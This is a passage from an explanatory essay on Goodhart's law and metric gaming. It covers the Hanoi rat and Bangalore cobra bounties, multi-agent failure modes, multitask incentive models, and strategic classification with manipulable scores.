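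The evidence from Hanoi is better. In 1902 the French authorities there feared a plague outbreak and began paying for dead rats. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed what followed from archives in France and Vietnam. He told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked for the tails and paid about a cent for each. After about three months they discovered live rats without tails, and then rat farms in villages outside the city. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin (northern Vietnam).

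Vann began with a file of about a hundred forms recording daily totals of rats killed, which he describes in an interview with Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The totals rose from a few hundred to more than 20,000 on one day and later fell to none, and nothing in the file explained why. The totals alone do not show that anyone was farming rats. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, the highest total came while the city was still using hired catchers, before it offered the bounty to everyone. The evidence of gaming comes from what officials found afterwards. Vann also told Saigoneer that the French were furious to be spending money on something that increased the number of rats. The daily totals cannot confirm this increase, because they counted only dead rats.

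In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the rat farms are a *normal cobra effect*. In their notation, the regulator's reward adds M_R to the agent's goal. The agent now wants a higher reading but cares no more than before about the regulator's goal. It therefore looks for a cause of the reading that the regulator overlooked, or that used to be constant, and changes it. Officials in Hanoi assumed that the number of tails depended on how many of the city's rats people killed. It also depended on how many rats people bred, but nobody had a reason to breed them until the city paid for tails. Cutting off a tail and letting the rat go was more direct, since it produced the tail without the death it was supposed to prove.

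### Searching harder among what already exists

In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the reward leads the agent to select more strongly for a high reading, which makes the regressional or extremal effect worse. The agent does not introduce a new cause. Manheim and Garrabrant give no example, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose a school can choose from ten teaching methods. Each adds g to learning and g + x to the test score, where x depends on how well the method suits the test. The values of g and x are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without a bonus for high scores, the school ignores scores when it picks a method, and on average neither learning nor the score changes. With a bonus, it picks the method with the highest score, which on average raises the score by about 2.2 points and learning by about 1.1. The pupils are better off, and the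 school has done nothing dishonest. But if scores matched learning on average before the bonus, they now overstate it, and a city that treats the whole rise as learning will think the bonus worked twice as well as it did.

A real bounty at Bangalore comes close to being an extremal case. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes how Edward Nicholson tested the reward there in 1873 at 8 annas per cobra. People from one group of villages brought him bags holding as many as 20 cobras. When he cut the rate to 3 annas, far fewer cobras arrived. Nicholson concluded that a low reward would not noticeably reduce the number of cobras, while a high one would lead people to hunt for them far away, leaving cobras "nearly as plentiful as ever in Bangalore."

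As long as people hunt near home, each cobra they hand in means one fewer in Bangalore. This stops being true once the price makes it worthwhile to bring cobras from far away, even if nobody breeds them. Nicholson predicted this but had not seen it happen, though the smugglers in Tonkin later did much the same with rats. One could also argue that snakes from elsewhere are a new cause of the count, which would make this a normal cobra effect. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions do not settle the question.

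### Failures among many agents

In an online draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim called the joint paper's treatment of the adversarial effect incomplete and said it focused "far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing." His 2019 paper drops that framing. It covers any situation in which an agent could have done well but ends up harming its own interests because of what other agents do, even if they intend no harm. Manheim wrote it for designers of interacting AI systems, but many of his examples come from markets and other human institutions. He describes five kinds of failure.

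*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not expect. Manheim's example is overfishing. Suppose a fish population can withstand a total catch of 10 tonnes, and four fleets in different regions each take 2. If each fleet raises its catch to 3, the total is 12 and the population collapses, although no fleet came near the limit on its own. Manheim also cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

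In a *coordination failure*, agents interfere with one another even though their goals are compatible. Suppose two laboratories each have 10 units of money and share a fixed resource in proportion to what they spend on applying for it. If each spends 1 unit, each gets half the resource and has 9 units left for research. If each spends 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Manheim compares this with scientists who put so much effort into seeking grants that they do less research.

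*Adversarial misalignment* appears again, but the victim no longer has to be a regulator. In one of Manheim's models, the opponent can see how noisy each of the victim's readings is and steers the victim towards the noisy ones. For example, a buyer may rely on appraisals and mark down the high ones to allow for their usual error. A seller can worsen the regressional effect without changing any appraisals by offering only highly appraised goods whose appraisals are much noisier than usual, so that the buyer does not mark them down enough.

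An opponent can also tamper with the evidence, which Manheim calls *input spoofing and filtering*. Spoofing adds false evidence, such as a fake review or an order on a financial market that the trader means to cancel. Filtering hides true evidence, as when a company discourages its least satisfied customers from leaving reviews or a trader makes some deals privately. Checking each published review for authenticity would catch the fakes but would not reveal that others are missing.

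*Goal co-option* goes further, because the opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can therefore change the victim's objective, data or output. For example, researchers have shown that changing a limited number of training labels can make a classifier much less accurate.

The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Manheim's draft used the Campbell's law model as an example of goal co-option, but the published paper lists it under adversarial misalignment. Manheim now treats incentive payments as something that can create or magnify any of the five failures, so cobra effects are no longer a separate family. The wider scope also includes cases that have little to do with Goodhart's law. For example, the two laboratories would waste money on applications even if every measure they used were perfect, because their overspending does not require any statistical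 relationship to collapse.

### Whether "adversarial" is a useful category

One objection to Manheim and Garrabrant's original list is that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and doesn't belong with the other three categories. Regressional, extremal and causal describe how the link between the measure and the goal fails, while "adversarial" describes who made it fail and what they wanted.

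Manheim and Garrabrant's account supports the second point. They say that agents produce adversarial effects through the other three categories, so the four overlap. A rat catcher who cuts off a tail and releases the rat has broken a causal link, and the case is also adversarial because he wanted the bounty. It would be clearer to treat mechanism and motive as separate questions about the same failure. For example, the school with the ten teaching methods wanted to raise its score, and the measure became misleading. But the school also taught better, so it is hard to call the case adversarial in the ordinary sense.

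The complaint about breadth also has some merit, because a remedy for one adversarial effect may not address another. If officials in Hanoi had required whole rats instead of just tails, they would have stopped people from releasing tailless rats, but others could still have farmed or smuggled rats.

But the same example gives a good reason to keep the category in some form. People who lose one easy way of collecting a bounty have a reason to find another, so a regulator cannot assume that a correction will last. An engineer who corrects for an instrument that reads too low in strong winds does not have this problem, because the instrument does not change in response to the correction.

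## How rewards direct effort towards what is measured

Officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats but paid for rat tails. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects many such mismatches from business, medicine, sport and government. One American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, but judged them by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but often kept quiet when they received too much. New employees soon learned to follow the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" when a doctor's statement left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had, as often happened.

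In the update, Kerr added a case from Broward County, Florida, where courts ask experts whether an elderly or disabled person is still competent. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fees may have influenced some verdicts, but the total is weak evidence of this, because people probably start such proceedings mostly when someone already seems clearly incapacitated.

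Kerr offers four explanations. Managers like simple numerical standards, they reward the most visible parts of a job, such as a professor's publications rather than the teaching, they sometimes put fairness ahead of efficiency, and they are sometimes hypocrites who already get the behaviour they really want. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of the arrangements he criticised. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may then have good reason to reward one thing while hoping for another. For example, a university might pay for research and rely on its professors' goodwill for teaching. Whether that is wise depends on how much teaching suffers when the reward for research goes up.

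### A teacher with two tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out a model of this trade-off. One of their examples is a teacher who divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. Suppose the city pays her b for each hour's worth of basic skills that shows up in the scores. As long as she still does some of both, the best rate is

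b = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + R).

B₁ is the value to the city of one more hour on basic skills, and B₂ the value of one more hour on higher-order thinking. The number d is how many hours the teacher takes away from higher-order thinking when she spends one more on basic skills. R accounts for risk. It grows with the noise in the test and with her dislike of uncertain pay, and it is zero if the test is exact.

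Suppose the test is exact and B₁ is 1. If B₂ is also 1 and d is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, half of what the basic skills are worth. If B₂ is 3 instead, the best rate is −0.5, so the city would want to penalise high scores. But the teacher could probably lower the scores without any loss to herself, which would make a penalty pointless, so the best the city can do is to pay no bonus. This is true even though the test measures basic skills perfectly, because the problem comes from the task that the test leaves out. If work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative, and with B₂ = 1 and d = −0.5 the best rate rises to 1.5.

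In another version of the model, flat pay is best for any teacher who can move her time freely between the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work and will do some without a bonus. Suppose this teacher willingly works 40 hours a week and does not mind how she divides them. The value of her work is the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each task, so neglecting either makes her work worthless. On a fixed wage, the city can ask her to spend 20 hours on each, and the value is 20. If it pays even a small bonus for test scores, an hour on basic skills earns her more than an hour on the other task. She moves all her time to basic skills, perhaps works a few hours longer, and the value falls to 0.

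The drop from 20 to 0 depends on two strong assumptions, that the teacher is indifferent between tasks and that the unmeasured task is essential. A teacher who likes some variety would not stop teaching higher-order thinking for a trivial bonus. The first formula covers such intermediate cases, in which the harm grows gradually with d.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why incentive pay is less common than simpler theories suggest. Builders' contracts for commercial projects often reward finishing on time, while contracts for home remodelling rarely do, even though delays are common and disruptive. They think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder who hurries cannot easily do worse work. They also mention another explanation, that homeowners often change their plans, which would void such a clause. In the American electronics industry,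 the firms that found it hardest to measure each salesperson's sales were the most likely to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents on commission. This correlation fits the model, but the firms may have differed in other ways. Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentive pay, states the general prediction that employers should avoid tying pay to performance where people can easily shift effort between activities.

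An employer can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, then offer strong rewards only to the first. A school could have different teachers for basic skills and for higher-order thinking. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and a teacher who explains fractions well may be teaching both skills and thinking at once.

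### The best reward for a distorted measure

So far the second task has been valuable but left out of the score, whereas gaming raises the score without adding value. A 1992 model by the economist George Baker covers both cases. In his model, an agent faces different situations and decides how hard to work in each. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is mathematically the same as choosing several kinds of effort at once. In that form, the result takes only a few lines to show.

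Let a = (a₁, a₂) be the amounts of two kinds of effort. The goal and the measure are

G = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and M = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂,

where f records how much each kind of effort is really worth and g how much it adds to the score. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, which is half of a₁² + a₂², so each further unit costs more than the last. The regulator pays a salary plus b for every point of M.

The agent chooses the effort that makes b(g·a) − |a|²/2 as large as possible. An extra unit of the first kind of effort earns bg₁ and costs a₁, so the agent stops when a₁ = bg₁, and likewise when a₂ = bg₂. The agent's effort is therefore a = bg. The reward rate decides how much effort the agent makes, and g alone decides how it is divided. The regulator has to set a salary that makes the job worth taking, so it ends up bearing the cost of the effort too. What matters to it is the value of the goal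 minus that cost:

f·a − |a|²/2 = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2.

This is largest when

b = f·g / |g|².

Now suppose the first action is real teaching and the second is pure gaming, such as drilling pupils on leaked questions. Teaching is worth 1 and adds 1 to the score, while gaming is worth nothing and adds 2. Then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), so f·g = 1, |g|² = 5 and the best rate is 0.2.

| Reward rate (b) | Teaching (a₁) | Gaming (a₂) | Measure (M) | Goal (G) | Cost of effort | Goal minus cost |
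|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

If the city could pay for teaching directly, it would get one unit of teaching at a cost of 0.5 and be 0.5 better off. With this test, it can gain at most 0.1. Any rate above 0.4 leaves it worse off than offering no reward, and at a rate of 1 it loses 1.5. A rate of 1 would be ideal if the score counted only teaching, so a city that trusted its test might well choose it.

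Even at that rate, pupils learn more than they would without a reward, and the loss comes entirely from the effort put into gaming. Learning falls only when gaming does harm or takes time from teaching. If each unit of gaming set pupils back by half a unit, f would be (1, −0.5), f·g would be 0, and the best bonus would be zero.

The regulator can achieve a share of the possible gain equal to the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, which here is one fifth. The scale of the measure does not matter. If teaching added 10 points to the score instead of 1 and gaming added 20, the city could divide the reward per point by ten and get the same result. Random noise does not matter either if the agent is indifferent to risk, so a very precise test can still be a poor basis for rewards.

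### Publishing the rule first

Banks, universities and employers often make a yes-or-no decision instead of paying for each point. Computer scientists call the study of how people respond to such rules *strategic classification*. They model the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others see that move before choosing. The regulator publishes its rule, and each agent then decides whether changing its reading is worthwhile. A regulator that anticipates these responses chooses a rule that suits the readings people will have afterwards. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) describes an influential 2016 version by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, which treats every change people make as gaming rather than real improvement.

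Suppose loan applicants who start with a score of 60 or more will repay and the rest will not. Getting the loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and gaming the score costs 0.1 a point, so nobody will raise their score by more than 10 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 60, everyone who starts above 50 gets a loan. If it publishes 70, only those who start above 60 get one, and these are the applicants the bank wants. But the good applicants who start between 60 and 70 now have to game the score to get a loan they deserve.

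The bank also has to know what gaming costs, and the cost has to be the same for everyone. If a point costs some applicants 0.05, they can reach 70 from any score above 50, and the bank lends to people who will not repay. If a point costs others 0.2, they can gain only 5 points, and the bank refuses a loan to one who starts at 62 and would repay it.

Raising the threshold also doesn't make bad borrowers more likely to repay. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) model applicants who can either change how they spend on their credit cards, which only makes them look better, or take a money-management course, which makes them more likely to repay. Applicants choose whichever raises their score most for the same effort. If that is the course, the bank can use its most accurate rule. But if a unit of effort adds 2 points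 through card spending and 1.5 through the course, applicants will all change their card spending. The bank could halve the weight it gives to card spending, so that a unit of effort there adds only 1 point, and applicants would take the course instead. However, card spending may help predict who will repay, so giving it less weight may make the rule less accurate. The paper's linear model assumes that each action takes the same effort for all applicants and that the same actions count as gaming for all of them.

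Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied more generally which kinds of effort a scoring rule can encourage. In their model, an agent can take several actions, and a table of numbers gives the effect of each action on each thing the regulator can observe. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a pupil's exam mark and 2 to the homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to whichever one the pupil cheats on. If the school counts only the exam, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of study earns 2. If it adds the two marks together, study earns 4 and cheating still earns 3, so the pupil studies, even though neither mark is harder to fake than before.

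No weighting would help if an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark. Half an hour of cheating on each would add 1.5 points to both, which is better under any rule that rewards higher marks. As Ahmadi and colleagues report, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for a single agent, if any such rule can encourage a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. Later work found that more complicated rules can sometimes do better than weighted sums when agents differ in what their effort achieves. The regulator can also encourage a wider range of good behaviour if real improvements last into later rounds and gaming has to start afresh each time.

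### Telling improvement from gaming

These models take it as given which actions count as gaming, but a real regulator often has to find out. In 2020 John Miller, Smitha Milli and Hardt connected the question with cause and effect. If an agent changes something that causes the goal, the goal changes too, and this is improvement. If the agent changes only something that goes along with the goal, or results from it, the reading rises and the goal stays where it was. (In the causal Goodhart effect, the regulator makes the change instead.)

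Yan and colleagues illustrate the test with admission to a research degree. Taking mathematics courses makes a student better at research and also raises the entrance exam score, whereas practising exam questions may raise only the score. To apply the test, a university has to know what causes what, which its old records may not show. Students who took more mathematics may be better researchers because the courses taught them something, or because able students choose mathematics. Yan and colleagues report that Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that designing the rule that produces the most improvement is at least as hard as working out the whole pattern of causes.

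A regulator can bring about improvement by rewarding a result of the goal, as well as by rewarding its causes. Yan and colleagues show this with a chain like the one from coursework to research ability to recommendation letters, where the letters result from ability but do nothing to produce it. Suppose each unit of coursework adds 1 point of ability, and each point of ability adds 2 points to the strength of a letter. Students can also strengthen the letter directly, such as by flattering the referee, which adds 1 point per unit of effort. Let the squares of their two efforts add up to at most 5. Students who want the strongest letter will put 2 units into coursework and 1 into flattery, which adds 5 points to the letter and 2 to their ability. Rewarding coursework directly would have added about 2.2 points of ability, so rewarding the letter improves ability nearly as much.

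If a point of ability adds only half a point to the letter, students will put 1 unit of effort into coursework and 2 into flattery, and their ability will rise by 1. The causal test therefore has to cover what people do to raise a reading, not just whether the measured item is a cause or a result of the goal.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to learn the causes. The institution rewards one item at a time and watches what else changes when people respond. For one class of costs, it needs only as many rounds as there are items. But they assume that people already understand the causes, that no hidden factor affects two items at once, and that the institution sees the outcome at the end of each round. A university might wait years to find out how good its students' research was, and the applicants in each round would be judged by a rule it chose partly as an experiment.

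### People just below the threshold

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models agents who, unlike the bank's applicants, don't know exactly what their efforts will achieve. Gaming, which the paper calls manipulation, takes less effort than improvement, but improvement tends to add more points. Agents compare how much each action raises their chance of acceptance with how much effort it takes.

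Suppose acceptance requires a score of 60 and is worth 1. Gaming takes effort equivalent to 0.1 and adds 0 to 10 points, while improvement takes effort equivalent to 0.4 and adds 10 to 20, with every amount in each range equally likely. Someone 2 points short has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding by gaming, which is worth 0.7 after subtracting the effort. Improvement is certain to succeed but is worth only 0.6, so this person games. For someone 5 points short, gaming succeeds half the time and is worth 0.4, so improvement is better. At 12 points short, gaming cannot succeed and improvement is worth 0.4. At 17 points short, neither is worth trying. In this example, people game only if they are less than 3 points below the threshold.

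Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that the people closest to the threshold choose gaming in every version of their model. If improvement is harder, some people further away also choose gaming, and if it is hard enough, nobody improves. Under some further assumptions about how scores are distributed, a firm that expects these responses sets a higher threshold than one that does not. Unqualified people then game less and qualified people game more. If improvement is easy enough, both groups also improve more, partly because some people who were just below the old threshold are now too far from the new one for gaming to work.

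This is a mathematical result, illustrated with simulations based on American credit-score statistics, not with observations of actual cheating. The paper suggests a possible parallel in reports that students who cheat typically have higher average grades. But a student with high grades is not necessarily just below a threshold that matters, so these reports do little to confirm the model.

### Agents who care about the goal

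Most of these agents want only the reward. Kerr concedes that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about doing their jobs well whatever the rewards, but he calls the rewarder in such cases only a "fortunate bystander". The rewarder may not be the cause of their good work, but the best size for the reward still depends on how much people care.

The earlier example with teaching and gaming can be extended to cover this. Suppose the teacher values each unit of learning at k, where k = 0 means that she does not care and k = 1 means that she cares as much as the city does. Her effort becomes a = kf + bg, and the best rate becomes

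b = (1 − k) × f·g / |g|².

The best rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 when k = 0.5, and to zero when k = 1. The zero rate agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that an employer and an agent with the same objective need no incentive pay.

A bonus that helps when teachers are selfish can therefore do harm when they are dedicated. At a rate of 0.3, the goal minus the cost of effort rises from 0 to 0.075 for a teacher with k = 0, but falls from 0.375 to 0.3 for a teacher with k = 0.5, because she was already teaching and the bonus mostly adds gaming. A school with equal numbers of each would gain nothing overall.

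Caring about learning does not by itself stop a teacher from gaming. In this example she games exactly as much as a selfish colleague on the same bonus, because gaming wastes her effort but does not hurt the pupils. If it did hurt them, she would do less of it. With half a unit of harm per unit of gaming and a rate of 0.2, the selfish teacher would do 0.4 units and the teacher with k = 0.5 would do 0.15. She might game even less if she also disliked cheating itself, but the formula does not include that.

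The model also assumes that k stays the same once the city starts paying for scores. But a bonus might make the teacher think of teaching as a way to earn points and care less about what pupils learn. For a teacher with k = 0.5, the best bonus raises the goal minus the cost of effort from 0.375 under a fixed salary to 0.4. If the same bonus lowered k to 0.4, the result would be 0.355, which is worse than under the fixed salary.

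## Why a score tells less as more depends on it

In the loan example, raising the threshold worked only if gaming the score was equally hard for every applicant. When some applicants know more tricks, have more money, or have fewer scruples than others, the bank cannot tell whether a high score comes from a reliable borrower or from someone who is good at raising scores.

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik studied this mixture in two papers. *Muddled Information* (2019) found that when agents have more to gain from a high score, the score reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would have done otherwise. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021) worked out how much weight someone using such a score should give it. The second paper treats everything agents do to raise their score as gaming, so it leaves out the useful effort that rewards can also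 encourage.

### Two traits in one number

Suppose a college uses a test to set the size of its scholarships. Its applicants differ in two ways. Each has a *natural action*, written η, which is the score she would get if nothing depended on it. Each also has a *gaming ability*, written γ, which determines how much she raises her score when something does depend on it, for example by paying for coaching in test technique. The college wants the award to match η and does not care about γ. But it sees only the score,

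x = η + mβγ.

Here β is the weight the college gives the score, so each extra point on the test adds β to the award. The number m is the same for all applicants and describes how easy the test is to manipulate.

Like the teacher choosing between teaching and gaming, an applicant stops raising her score when one more point would cost her as much as it brings. If raising it by d points costs d²/(2mγ) and each point brings her β, she stops at d = mβγ. Doubling the award's value to everyone would change scores as much as halving the cost of coaching, so m can also stand for the stakes.

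Suppose m = 1 and there are two applicants, one with η = 2 and γ = 1, the other with η = 1 and γ = 2. If the college ignores the test, they score 2 and 1. With a weight of 0.5 they score 2.5 and 2, and with a weight of 1 they both score 3. The college can then no longer distinguish them from their scores, although nothing it cares about in either applicant has changed.

If η and γ are uncorrelated across applicants, the share of the variance in scores that comes from η is

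Var(η) / (Var(η) + m²β²Var(γ)).

When both variances and m equal 1, this share is 80 per cent at a weight of 0.5 and 50 per cent at a weight of 1. Raising m to 2 while keeping the weight at 1 lowers it to 20 per cent. The expression has the same form as the one for shrinking a noisy school score. The city could measure the noise in that score once and rely on the result because the noise was luck, whereas the noise here depends on the college's own rule.

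The 2019 result does not depend on these exact formulas. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe it as holding under general assumptions about what agents gain and what they give up by gaming.

### How much weight to give the score

The college sets the award at y = βx + β₀, where β₀ is a constant. The error in an applicant's award is

y − η = mβ²γ − (1 − β)η + β₀.

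The college can choose β₀ so that these errors average zero, which removes the average amount of gaming. For uncorrelated traits, the average squared error is then

Loss = (1 − β)²Var(η) + m²β⁴Var(γ).

The first term arises because a low weight makes the awards of strong and weak applicants too similar. The second arises because part of the award goes to gaming. A higher weight makes applicants game more and makes each point of gaming add more to the award, so the error from gaming contains β², which becomes β⁴ when the error is squared.

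The table shows the results when m and both variances are 1. Its last column gives the weight that would be best for the scores each rule produces if those scores did not change.

| Weight (β) | Loss from underusing the score | Loss from gaming | Total loss | Best weight for the resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
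| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A naive college might study the test in a year when no money depends on it. It would find that scores match η exactly, so it would set the weight at 1. Once applicants respond, its loss is 1, which is no better than if it ignored the test and gave everyone the same award.

The college could then adjust the weight to suit the new scores, for which the best weight is only 0.5. If it adopts that weight, applicants game less, and the best weight for the next year's scores is 0.8. The next two weights are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where the rule produces the scores for which it is the best rule. This is an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody gains by changing behaviour alone. The loss there is 0.32.

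The college can do better if it can *commit*, which means fixing its rule in advance and keeping to it even when the data later support a different one. The best weight to commit to is about 0.59, which gives a loss of 0.29. The resulting scores would justify a weight of 0.74, but if the college switched to that weight, next year's applicants would expect it and game more.

Underusing the score helps because 0.68 is the best weight for the scores the college receives, so a small cut does little harm, and it makes the scores more informative. Cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.63 loses the college about 0.010 because it uses the scores less well, but gains it about 0.034 because they contain less gaming. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best committed weight is always lower than any positive equilibrium weight, even when the two traits are correlated.

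In this example, commitment reduces the loss by only about 9 per cent. When the traits are uncorrelated, the weight the college commits to is always more than 79 per cent of the equilibrium weight. The gain from commitment can be much larger if good applicants tend to be bad at gaming. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which the equilibrium is almost as bad as ignoring the score, while commitment gives nearly perfect awards.

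These results cover only rules in which each extra point adds the same amount to the award. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge in the slides that more complicated rules can typically do better, but simple ones are easier to check and to commit to.

### What a second audience does to the score

Now suppose an employer starts using the same test scores to set starting salaries. The employer gives them the same weight as the college does, and applicants know about both uses and value the salary as much as the scholarship. An extra point now earns an applicant 2β instead of β, so she raises her score by 2βγ. This is the same as doubling m. The equilibrium weight falls to 0.5, and the college's loss rises from 0.32 to 0.50, although its test, applicants and goal haven't changed.

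The calculation can be repeated for any number of audiences that use the score in the same way.

| Audiences | Equilibrium weight for each | Points of gaming per unit of γ | Loss for each audience | Loss if all commit to the best common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With ten audiences, each audience gives the score less than a third of the weight a single audience would. Applicants still game the score about three times as much, because a higher score now helps them with all ten. Only 20 per cent of the variance in scores comes from natural action, compared with 68 per cent when the college was the only audience. Commitment does little to offset this, even if all the audiences agree on a weight.

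*Muddled Information* makes the general point that showing agents' actions to more observers can worsen the information available to existing ones. Frankel and Kartik call this a new externality, meaning a harm that the new observers impose on others. If the employer previously knew nothing about the applicants, sharing the score cuts its loss from 1 to 0.50 and the combined loss of the college and the employer from 1.32 to 1.00. The college's loss of accuracy therefore does not by itself mean that the score should have stayed private. However, the burden of gaming on applicants more than doubles in this example.

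The college's loss depends on applicants knowing about the second audience. If the employer obtained the scores secretly, applicants would keep gaming them as if only the college used them. The employer would then have a loss of 0.32, and the college would be no worse off. Publicity matters in this model because it changes how much agents expect to gain from a higher score, even if the score contains the same information as before. The effect of publishing a score therefore also depends on what readers do with it, and a thousand people who looked at the test results out of curiosity would add nothing to m.

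Lenders are no longer the only users of credit reports. Insurers use them to set premiums, landlords to choose tenants, and public and private employers to decide whom to hire (Hynes 2017, *“Maximum Possible Accuracy” in Credit Reports*). Someone who wants a flat and a job as well as a loan has more reason to work on their report than someone who wants only the loan. It is harder to say whether this has made the reports less useful to lenders. The chief economist of the ratings company Moody's told Bloomberg in 2017 that credit-scoring models "may not be telling us the same thing that they have historically" because people were working so hard on their scores. That is an expert's impression, and it does not separate the effect of these new uses from that of cheaper advice on how to raise a score.

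### When gaming does not destroy information

In the main model, a score becomes less informative because some people game more than others. If everyone has the same gaming ability, the score can keep all its information. Suppose every applicant has γ = 2, and m and the weight both equal 1. Each score is then exactly 2 points too high, so the college can subtract 2 and recover η perfectly. The applicants have wasted money on coaching, but the college has lost no information.

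Even when everyone games a score equally, information can be lost if the score has a maximum. If the test stops at 10 and everyone adds 2 points, all applicants with a natural score of 8 or more will get 10, and the college cannot tell them apart. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model of this kind that here, too, giving the score less weight improves accuracy.

Another exception comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. In a standard signalling model, a high reading always costs less to reach for people of higher quality. For example, a worker of quality q might have to spend x²/(2q) to reach a reading of x, while employers pay each worker what they believe her quality to be. If employers take the reading at face value, the worker chooses x to make x − x²/(2q) as large as possible, which gives x = q, so the employers are right. If pay becomes twice as valuable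 to workers, all their readings rise by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. Employers who divide the readings by √2 still learn each worker's quality exactly, so the higher stakes do not reduce the information in the readings.

The college cannot rely on this, because an applicant with a low η and a high γ may get a high score more easily than a better applicant. If applicants differ in two traits and either one can raise the score, the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

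Revealing information also has a cost for Spence's workers. In this example, each spends half the value of her pay on reaching her reading. The cost can be much greater in a contest. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) found that when one of N candidates wins everything in a signalling tournament, a share (N − 1)/N of the surplus is lost, which is nine tenths with ten candidates.

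A college may also want to know about gaming ability, since someone who prepares well for an admissions test may prepare well for later exams too. Raising the stakes then helps, because it makes differences in γ show up more strongly in the score. Frankel and Kartik's 2021 paper finds that, with m = 1 and uncorrelated traits, the college should give the score more weight than in equilibrium, instead of less, if γ makes up more than 38 per cent of what the college wants to match.

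The relation between the traits matters as well. Applicants from richer families may have both better schooling and better access to coaching, which makes η and γ positively correlated. Scores then mislead the college less, because the people who gain most from gaming are often the ones who would have scored well anyway. On a sales platform the correlation may be negative, since sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If the correlation is −0.8 and both variances are 1, the covariance between a product's rating and its quality is

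1 − 0.8mβ.

The correlation becomes negative once mβ exceeds 1.25, so higher-rated products then tend to be worse. Frankel and Kartik find that the loss under the best committed rule increases with m, whatever the correlation.

### Why competing users do not underuse a score

Even a college that is the only user of a test may find it hard to stick to its rule. Each year's scores would justify a weight of 0.74, but the rule requires 0.59. An admissions officer who looks only at that year's applicants will see the rule causing avoidable mistakes.

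With many colleges the problem is worse. Suppose they all agree on a weight of 0.59, and then one small college raises its weight to 0.74. This barely changes how much applicants game, so the college's own loss falls from 0.29 to 0.26. Every other college has the same reason to raise its weight. As they do, applicants game more, until all the colleges are back at a weight of 0.68 and a loss of 0.32. They all make worse decisions than they would under the agreement, even though each has used its data correctly.

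For this reason Frankel and Kartik treat the equilibrium weight as a prediction of what happens when many banks use credit scores or many colleges use admissions tests. They suggest that a government might improve accuracy by intervening, or users by colluding. They also extrapolate from the model that admissions become less accurate as colleges compete more, but the model leaves out other effects of competition, such as a college developing a better test of its own.

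Website owners adapt their pages to a large search engine's particular ranking rule, so the engine can expect less manipulation if it makes its ranking less sensitive to features that owners can easily change. The same is true of a large sales platform and its reviews. Such a company still has to keep to its rule after manipulation falls and the data look more reliable.

Some practical evidence suggests that scoring rules work better when they account for gaming. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, reports that Daniel Björkegren and colleagues estimated a similar model in a field experiment. The rule they derived from it outperformed one trained without considering manipulation.

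### Scores built from several features

Most scores that matter combine several measurements. The American FICO credit score, for instance, uses the length of a borrower's credit history and the share of their available credit in use. A borrower can game the second figure by spreading the same spending over more cards.

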